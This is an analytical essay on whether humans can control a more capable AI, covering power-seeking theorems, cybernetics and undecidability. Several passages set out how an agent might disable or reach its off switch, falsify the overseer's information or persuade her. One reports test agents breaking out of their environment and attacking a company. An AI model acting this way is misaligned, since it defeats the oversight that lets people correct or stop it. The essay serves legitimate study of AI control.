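But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could play millions of games against itself, the prisoner can't practise escaping. If the walls are solid and the masters never act on his advice, he may not escape even after a century of thought. Vinge's story is convincing because the prisoner has a data link, and because the masters must want something from him or they wouldn't have built it.

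### Is intelligence power?

Critics of the second premise often say that its defenders confuse intelligence with power. Learning how to do something usually takes experiments, and doing it takes access to people or equipment. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops this argument with the example of Archimedes, who was perhaps as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus and measurements of the speed of light, and could not have obtained them by thinking harder.

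Luuk defines intelligence as skill in choosing which hypotheses to test, holding knowledge and computing power fixed. In his model, an agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success on each test is β + (1 − β)r. Compare a very intelligent agent (β = 0.9) with an ordinary one (β = 0.1):

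- If half the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the intelligent agent is about 1.7 times as fast.
- If one in ten is productive, they are 0.91 and 0.19, and it is about 4.8 times as fast.
- As productive hypotheses become rarer still, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 and never exceeds it.

Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a sudden takeover faces a dilemma, because intelligence brings a large advantage only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world, finding out which ones fail takes time that intelligence cannot remove. In his simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took a hundred. Requiring approval at certain steps reduced the intelligent agent's advantage in the fast setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, though adding the same delay to both sides of such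 a ratio always shrinks it.

The model is more useful for illustrating the bottleneck than for measuring it. β is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, which guarantees a ceiling. Both agents also choose from the same list of hypotheses and run the same tests at the same speed, whereas good scientists stand out partly by thinking of new hypotheses and of experiments that settle several questions at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and does not describe deployed AI systems.

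Bostrom replied to this kind of objection in *Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, so its makers could not count on keeping it ignorant. Luuk answers that such inferences become knowledge only when an experiment confirms them, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But the example also supports Bostrom, because the prediction was right 48 years before the detection. An agent can act on beliefs the scientific community has not accepted, as long as it is right often enough, and it can test a plan by carrying it out. Bostrom's reply is still limited, because many physical theories fit the same meagre evidence and only one of them will make a device work.

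Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains, where software can test an attack on other software in a fraction of a second and run thousands of trials at once. He thinks a rapid escape is possible there, so he recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by making critical actions require physical keys or the approval of several people. Separate approvals would also make persuasion less effective, because convincing one official would not be enough. Luuk grants that such measures would be futile if every complex system has a flaw through which a superintelligence could reach critical controls. But he argues that whether a given system has such a flaw, and whether an intruder could use it before the defenders react, depends on how people built the system.

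An agent may also have nothing to discover. A system that plans a country's electricity supply already has the knowledge and access to cause a national blackout, because people gave it both. The objection from experiments is therefore convincing for an agent that must invent new physical technology, but much less so for one that works through computers or already runs something important.

### Why different aims would lead to resistance

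The third premise is trivial in one sense, because if an agent's aims differ from yours, some action will serve its aims and not yours. Thorstad gives the example of a slightly misaligned system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. It has a reason to serve more tea than you would like, but this hardly threatens your control. Instrumental convergence makes the premise alarming, because it implies that even agents with harmless aims have a reason to oppose their overseers.

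In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue its aim. It also has a reason to protect its present aims, since an agent that wants many paperclips will expect fewer of them if somebody changes it to want few. And it has a reason to seek more money, more energy and better reasoning, which would help with almost any aim. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Four years later Bostrom generalised the idea. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

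Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If he is right, makers can't expect an agent to abandon a bad goal as it becomes more intelligent.

How much a machine is likely to resist control depends on its aim. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay in operation because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that this reason lasts only as long as the errand. Broad aims with no obvious end give an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources for much longer.

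### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers suspect that this line of thought projects human traits onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued that people's wish to survive and dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that machines with a different origin need not share it. Turner and colleagues set out to show that a tendency to seek power could arise without that instinct.

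They model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action that leads to another state, and it collects the reward attached to the state it is in. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The agent always follows the best policy for its rewards. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. Roughly, this is how much reward per step an agent can get from s onwards if nobody yet knows what it will find rewarding.

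In a simple example, each state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever and keeps getting that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in a room with two states can move to the one with the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two random draws is 2/3 on average, so the agent has more power in the room than when shut down.

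The theorem does not depend on drawing the rewards in this way. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. Then if you take any assignment of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way, the first action will be optimal at least as often as the second. Shutdown offers a single future, and most other situations include a copy of it, so for most rewards the agent does best to avoid shutdown.

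Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In four of them a fruit has the highest value, so Pac-Man goes right and survives.

They also drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. The agent only has to be "retargetable", which means that swapping the inputs to its decision procedure can swap its choice from death to survival. An agent that always goes left is not retargetable, but one that picks an outcome at random is. The random agent survives two times out of three, though nobody would say that it wants to survive. "Seeking power" in these results therefore means little more than ending up more often in the larger set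 of outcomes.

The theorems avoid the charge of anthropomorphism because they do not rely on instinct. They are less informative about systems that people will actually train, because the 2019 model assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, and "most" counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, while training favors some over others. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that rewards shape a trained network without necessarily becoming its goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later extended the results to agents that learn their own goals.

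### Philosophers against convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with many aims. The second is that many agents will pursue those things. The third, which the case for catastrophe needs, is that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

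He also objects to the counting in the theorems. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the ways to reassign the values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An agent's upbringing or training determines its values, and the number of bad alternatives has little effect on them.

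His other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is the agent's best choice under most rewards. Either adding Dreamland is an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would treat its many states as much the same, so the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent would do. The second seems right, because the number of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

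None of this shows that training will give AI systems the values that Thorstad's upbringing gave him. Part of his evidence is that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right reasons. But a system's answers are weak evidence of how it will act. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, described an incident during tests at OpenAI. Over a thousand AI agents faced tasks that were impossible to solve legitimately. They set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them broke out of their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, said the agents put a lot of effort into getting better internet access because it might be generally useful. This supports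 Thorstad's second claim for some current systems. It does not establish the third, since the agents seem mostly to have been trying to pass the test.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He defines one situation as giving more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. For example, survival gives an agent more power than death, because a surviving agent could usually bring about the results of its own death by doing nothing.

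In practice, though, most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no general ranking by power will predict what the agent does in all of them. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third prefers the first option, which has an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the others prefers the second, which has an expected utility of 3/5 rather than 1/2. You can't say which option gives the agent more power, in any sense that predicts behaviour, until you know something about its aims.

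Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents of the kind he models would be tempted to seek such power, unless they were already doing very well or the attempt required a great sacrifice. In a world with many strong parties, where nobody can hope for that much power, convergence predicts much less. Power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any of them suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as the third premise describes.

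The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical, arguing that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents towards certain choices. He adds that even a bias towards keeping options open need not lead an agent to disempower people, since that would leave it with fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that, given some assumptions about persistence, people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so the argument does not depend on goals being drawn at random. But it concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

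The third premise requires only an incentive. An overseer can lose control of an agent without any catastrophe, so the argument does not need Thorstad's third claim. But without that claim, "losing control" might mean only that an agent occasionally cuts corners. Anyone who wants to conclude that the results would be disastrous has to argue separately that the difference in aims will be large.

### What the overseer has on her side

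The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because it rules out every remedy, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Three proposed remedies get most of the attention.

People build the agent, so they act first. Vinge expected the worst from machines more intelligent than people, but he still wrote that "we are the initiators" and can choose the initial conditions, though he compared this to setting off an avalanche with a well-placed nudge. He doubted that makers could build in rules for the agent to obey, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would build a version without them. This argument is about what people will do, so it leaves open whether a safe design exists.

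Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes a further difficulty, that whoever approves a more intelligent agent's design must do so without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Deep Blue's programmers managed this because they had written the procedure that ranked winning positions above losing ones. The makers of today's language models train them instead of writing such a procedure, so they can't determine a model's aims by reading one.

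The overseer may also find it easier to check the agent's work than to do it, or she may have help from other machines nearly as capable as the agent. Either would narrow the gap without making her more intelligent. But if she has to rely on the agent's word to check its work, or if the helpers share its aims, she faces the same circularity that Good's proviso led to.

The theories in the following sections each bear on one or two of the premises:

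| Theory | Premise | How it bears on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 1: control requires foresight or recognition | Supports it, with arguments that a controller must in some respects match what it controls |
| Computability | 2: some effective actions escape the overseer | Supports it, with proofs that no single test can recognise every harmful program |
| Complexity theory and debate | 2: some effective actions escape the overseer | Attacks it, since a judge may recognise a good answer that she could not have found |
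| Chains of overseers | 4: nothing makes up the difference | Attacks it, by giving the overseer capable helpers |
| Principal–agent economics and political theory | 1 and 3: foresight, and reasons to act against the overseer | Attack both, since people already use incentives and institutions to manage experts they cannot follow |
| Decision theory of agents that accept correction | 3: different aims give a reason to resist | Attacks it, by looking for agents that have no reason to resist correction even if their aims are wrong |

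## Cybernetics: must a controller match what it controls?

Cybernetics seems to support the premise that control requires foresight or recognition, because one of its best-known results, the law of requisite variety, implies that a controller must in some way match what it controls. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law in the 1950s. Variety here means the number of different states something can take.

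In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) presented the law as a game played on a table, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The disturbance determines the row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only one.

Suppose overnight rain raises a reservoir by 1 to 12 centimetres, and the keeper's gate has three settings. A closed gate leaves the water level unchanged, a half-open gate lowers it by 4 centimetres, and a fully open gate lowers it by 8. Each cell shows the final level in centimetres above or below normal, and the bold cells mark choices that produce the fewest different levels.

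| Rain (cm) | Closed | Half open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | −3 | −7 |
| 2 | **2** | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | **3** | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | **4** | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | **1** | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | **2** | −2 |
| 7 | 7 | **3** | −1 |
| 8 | 8 | **4** | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | **1** |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | **2** |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | **3** |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | **4** |

No column contains the same outcome twice, and the law depends on this condition. Each setting therefore produces a given level after at most one amount of rain. Three settings can bring at most three of the twelve amounts to the same level, so at least 12/3 = 4 levels remain, however clever the keeper is. In general, d disturbances and r responses leave at least d/r outcomes.

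Ashby preferred to measure variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In base-2 logarithms, the keeper faces 3.58 bits of disturbance and has 1.58 bits of response, which leaves 2 bits, or four levels. Ashby summarized the principle as "only variety can destroy variety".

The law counts outcomes but doesn't measure how bad they are. If the three settings lowered the water by 0, 1 and 2 centimetres instead, the keeper could still reduce the possible levels to four, but they would be 1, 4, 7 and 10 centimetres, and the highest might flood the valley.

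Responses also help only if they depend on the disturbance. Ashby proved a version of the law for events with different probabilities, using entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) + H(response | disturbance) − H(response).

The middle term is the uncertainty that remains about the response once you know the disturbance. If the keeper chose her setting by rolling a die, this term would equal the last one and cancel it, and her three settings would achieve nothing. If her gauge showed only "high" or "low", she could match at most two settings to the rain, and at least six levels would remain. An overseer therefore needs not only ways to act on the agent but also information about it.

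### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made a stronger claim, stated in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). If this were true in the everyday sense of "model", an overseer would need a working replica of the agent in her head, and she could hardly have one if the agent were much more intelligent than she is.

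The theorem itself is more modest. Events in the system occur with fixed probabilities, and each event, together with the regulator's response, determines an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so its responses are a function of the system's events.

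The proof is short. Suppose that after 5 centimetres of rain the keeper sometimes opens the gate halfway, ending at 1 centimetre, and sometimes leaves it closed, ending at 5. If 1 centimetre is the more common level over all nights, she would make the levels more predictable by always opening the gate halfway after that much rain. If 5 is more common, she would do so by always leaving it closed. So a regulator isn't optimal if it responds to the same situation in ways that lead to different outcomes. It could still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but that would be needlessly complex.

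Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that this notion of a model is very weak, since a regulator that copied its input would qualify. So would one that always gave the same response, because a constant is also a function. An overseer who switched off every agent without examining any would therefore count as a model of them all. The notion of "optimal" is weak too, because a regulator that flooded the valley to the same depth every night would count as optimal, since its outcomes would be perfectly predictable.

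Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator that is more complex than necessary need not be a model of the system it regulates. Their proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, though *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* offers a version without this assumption.

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must contain something worth calling a model. It must store information before it receives the decision it has to make, it must keep that storage to a minimum, and the possible decisions must be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities it assigns to the system's states matters to at least one of them. The least it can store while still deciding optimally is then equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the system. An overseer who must be ready to redirect an agent in many different ways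 is roughly in this position. An overseer who only decides whether to stop the agent can ignore any information that doesn't affect that decision.

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model of their surroundings. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these agents by proving a different theorem. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them. These beliefs are attributed by the observer, however, and may be trivial. None of these results shows that an overseer has to understand an agent to control it.

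### What AI safety takes from the law

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the law twice in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They first cite it to claim that safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as the system it controls. Later they discuss the limits of human operators, such as thinking speed and attention to detail, and infer that the controlling system needs at least as much "expressivity" as the controlled one, even when AI assistants help the humans. They leave open how to measure expressivity.

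If expressivity means the range of different things a system can do, this would mean that a superintelligence is very hard to control. But the inference goes beyond the law, which compares responses with disturbances, not with the complexity of whatever produces them. Ashby warned against blaming a system's size for difficulties that come from the variety of its disturbances. He added that someone facing too much variety should look for constraints, patterns that make the real variety smaller than it seems. If only three of the twelve amounts of rain ever fell, three settings could be enough to hold the water at one level.

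The overseer also doesn't have to supply all the variety herself. Ashby imagined a water bath that needs a hundred corrections a day, each up or down, or 36,500 bits of selection a year. If specifying a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, its owner gets about 36 times as much regulation as she put in. Twenty men who could never adjust two thousand rooms by hand might similarly be able to maintain the air conditioners that do. The law still applies to the men and machines together, so Song and colleagues may be right about the controlling system as a whole. But it doesn't follow that the people in it must match the agent, as long as they can trust the machines.

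### The off switch

The inference also leaves out the condition that no column repeats an outcome. Suppose the reservoir has a drain that empties it completely. This adds a fourth column with "empty" in all twelve cells, which violates the condition. Opening the drain produces the same outcome for all twelve disturbances. Similarly, if an agent can do nothing once it is off, an overseer with an off switch can stop it without knowing which of a million plans it was about to carry out.

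Ashby had set such tables aside as "too easy to be of interest", though they may be the ones that interest an overseer most. He did extend the law to cover them. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the bound falls by log k. For the drain, k is 12, which removes the bound. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes this reduction as buffering. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which blocks many kinds of blow without the tortoise responding, whereas a fencer has to parry each thrust separately. Fuses and bank vaults work like the shell.

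But an empty reservoir supplies no water. Suppose the keeper wants the level at exactly 1 centimetre and drains the reservoir whenever she can't achieve that. She succeeds after 1, 5 or 9 centimetres of rain and has to drain it after the other nine amounts, so the reservoir is useful in only a quarter of the cases. If she accepts any level from 1 to 4 centimetres, she never has to drain it. In general, if she has r ways of steering and accepts m outcomes, she can keep the reservoir useful in at most m × r of the d cases, provided that each way of steering gives a different outcome in each case. So the law allows an overseer to stop a more complex agent, but limits how finely the overseer can steer it while keeping it useful.

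Unlike the drain, a real off switch can also have different results in different situations. Song and colleagues point out that after a shutdown another system may have to take over critical tasks such as driving. Switching off a car's driving system is harmless in a garage but dangerous on a motorway, so the cells in the "off" column are not all the same.

So far the agent has been the disturbance, but Ashby also described an arrangement that would suit an overseer much better. In one of his tables, each of the three rows contains the outcomes a, b and c once. A controller names the outcome she wants, and the regulator, which must obey her, produces it whatever the disturbance. She needs only three instructions, one for each outcome, and can know nothing about the disturbances, like a taxi passenger who just gives an address. If a capable agent were the regulator, its intelligence would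 add to the overseer's control, because a better regulator produces the outcome she names more reliably. Ashby could stipulate that the regulator obeys, but the makers of an agent have to ensure that it does.

### Variety without intelligence

A shuffled pack of cards has no intelligence but a great deal of variety, because it can end up in about 8 × 10^67 different orders. Conversely, a brilliant doctor who can only blink yes or no after a stroke has just two responses at any moment, but may still diagnose better than anyone else in the hospital. Her variety grows over time, because twenty answers in a row can form about a million different sequences. Anyone who limits an agent to yes or no should therefore measure how much it can convey over the whole period.

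This matters because human overseers have plenty of variety. The engineer at the power company can type any of about 2 × 10^28 possible twenty-letter messages, but she doesn't know which one to send. Ashby suggested that intelligence may amount to a "power of appropriate selection", and having enough responses does not give anyone that power. An overseer may therefore easily meet the minimum the law sets and still be unable to judge the proposal in front of her.

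### When the agent can reach the switch

In the simple game, if every row has an acceptable cell and the regulator can find it, the regulator wins whether the rows come from the weather or from a brilliant enemy. This holds because Ashby took the table as given, let the regulator see the row before choosing, and assumed that the regulator finishes acting before the outcome begins to form. An intelligent agent may be able to change all three conditions.

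If the agent controls the gauge and makes it show the same reading every night, the keeper has nothing to match her settings to, and the reservoir can again end up at any of the twelve levels unless she drains it every time. If the agent jams the drain, she again can't limit the reservoir to fewer than four levels. It could also act before she has time to respond, or persuade her that the drain is dangerous. An agent that would achieve less if switched off has a reason to do these things. Ashby briefly discussed contests in which the two sides take turns, such as a predator hunting its prey or a game of chess, but left them to game theory.

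The off switch is considerably weaker if the agent and the overseer take turns. The agent might use its first move to disable the switch in a way that looks harmless, and its second to do what the overseer would have wanted to stop. With the switch, she does not have to recognise every harmful plan, but she still has to recognise a plan directed at the switch.

The overseer can't rely on learning from her mistakes here either. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause, using a cow as their example. One centre in the cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can warm itself before its temperature falls. Correcting errors afterwards works well when a cow is briefly a little cold, but not when the first error an overseer notices is that her switch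 no longer works. She would therefore have to keep the switch out of the agent's reach from the start, as a chess program's switch already is.

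## Computability: what no test of a program can guarantee

Results going back to 1936 imply that nobody can write an automatic test that reads any program and always reports correctly whether it will ever do harm. An overseer who has to recognise plans against her off switch could use such a test, because the agent is a program and may write other programs. Several authors have concluded that nobody can control a superintelligence, but that conclusion requires much more than the mathematics.

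### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. A program that adds two numbers halts after a few steps, while one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never halts. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might still halt later.

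The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program and input. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. We could then write a program that applies H to its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H answers "halts", the program loops forever, and if H answers "runs forever", the program stops. H is wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

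Only a collection of questions can be undecidable. For any yes-or-no question about a single program, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. Harmlessness is a property of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as being under a hundred lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

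### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They suppose that somebody has defined harm precisely and written a perfect test for it. The test takes any program and any input, and reports whether running the program on that input will harm people. They then derive a contradiction:

1. Choose any program T and any input I.
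2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is a calculation with no connection to the outside world. If T never halts on I, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine, so it is harmless.
4. If T does halt on I, HaltHarm goes on to the routine and harms people.
5. The test's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

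This proves that no test works perfectly for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They infer that predicting whether it will do harm is as hard as predicting this for every program. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, and they conclude that no algorithm can carry out such a strategy. The Max Planck Society, where two of them worked, gave its announcement a blunter title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

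That title goes well beyond the theorem. The paper defines containment as preventing every harmful action and no harmless ones. An overseer who never switches the machine on prevents all harm from it but fails by this definition. The theorem doesn't rule out success for an overseer who is willing to refuse some harmless actions. Also, a machine that can run any program may never run a troublesome one.

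Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate tests may be possible, with an error rate that in the best case is as small as you like but never zero. They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones confidently every day. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence. This doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able and willing to do, not from the theorem, which applies equally to the phone.

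### One program or every program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the proof but rejects the conclusion, because makers need only a good argument about the program they have built, not a test that works for every program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have applied formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to a whole operating system.

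They also objected to the assumption about simulating any program, because makers could design a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs. A person with paper and pencil could carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, so this ability does not make them unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to formal verification. They thought it worked only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. They illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) that halts after writing at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify them all, and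 in 2021 nobody had settled even the five-state case.

An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case in 2024. It proved that a machine discovered in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, runs the longest of all five-state machines that halt. The group used general methods for most of the competing machines and separate proofs for the few that those methods couldn't settle. CSER was therefore right that particular arguments can settle particular cases, but this proof came 35 years after the machine was discovered, even though the machine has only five states.

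Language models are a much harder case, because nobody knows how to prove that a trained network of billions of numbers will never do harm. Such a proof would also need a precise definition of harm, which nobody has. CSER acknowledged that programs may be unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk. It suggested that makers forbid arbitrary programs, but this would limit the many AI agents that are useful because they write and run programs.

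### Building from safe parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue from Rice's theorem that makers should build safety in from the start instead of looking for it in a finished system. Makers would prove that a few components are safe and that a few ways of combining them preserve safety, then build only with those. They could build infinitely many systems this way and know that each was safe, but they would have to do without many other safe systems.

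Halting is a good example of a property that carries over when parts are combined. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always halts, and so does any stack of such layers. If the inputs also have a fixed length, the makers could in principle check the network by testing every input. But there are 2^L inputs of L bits, which is more than 10^240 for a hundred characters of text at eight bits each.

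Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces an output that fails the judge's test. At the power company, the judge could easily block every command that cuts off a hospital. But requiring it to block every command that would eventually cause a blackout would bring back the engineer's original problem. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

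An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains how loops undermine the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece, and developers ensure that it stops by limiting the number of pieces. An AI agent is typically a program that calls such a model repeatedly, so the agent may run forever even though each call finishes. The judge has also examined only single outputs, and a series of acceptable outputs can have an unacceptable result, as when the correspondence agent turned down the students' meetings one by one. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which they say would make its alignment decidable but would not make it aligned.

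### What a gatekeeper can confirm

It is easier to confirm that a program is harmful than that it is harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, describes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can read each program and run it for any length of time, but must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

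Suppose the rule is never to open a certain safe. If a program opens it at step 5,000, that number is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for 5,000 steps and check. Running a program for long enough will therefore reveal any violation. But if the safe is still closed after 5,000 steps, the program may open it at the next one. The gatekeeper can certify some programs as safe, such as those with no instruction for opening the safe, but no system of certificates covers every safe program. Such a system would certify every HaltHarm-style program whose calculation never halts, and the halting problem would then be decidable.

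Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an exception. The safe will stay closed forever only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program. In Pérez-Acle's tests, the program passed every trial of up to a million steps. A similar program for the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

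Two other rules are worse, because watching does not even catch every violation.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every safe program? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No | The safe may open at the next step |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No | Reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have stopped short may only be slow |
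| Answer every customer eventually | No | No | There is always another customer, and one who never gets an answer looks like one who is still waiting |

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period and see what happens. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that. Suppose the limit is T steps, and a program runs the gatekeeper on its own code. If the gatekeeper approves the program, it opens the safe, and if the gatekeeper rejects it, it does nothing. A gatekeeper that finishes well before step T is wrong either way. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers against programs built like this, each only a few hundred characters long. The one that ran the program for the full period was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

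Real computers have finite memory, but that doesn't make it practical to check every program they can run. A program with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and a checker that is right about all such programs needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. A hundred bits can store only about a dozen letters, but a computer that did a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to do 2^100 steps.

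Pérez-Acle's positive result is that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It doesn't have to classify every program. Safe programs that nobody needs, such as the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true, can stay off the list. The Linux operating system has a checker of this kind for small programs that run inside its core. The checker admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

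Such lists can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program in some tiny, finite models of a computer. A list that allowed only programs without the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9% of the safe programs in models with three states, but only 47.3% in models with five. An overseer must therefore either give up some useful programs or work harder to prove them safe.

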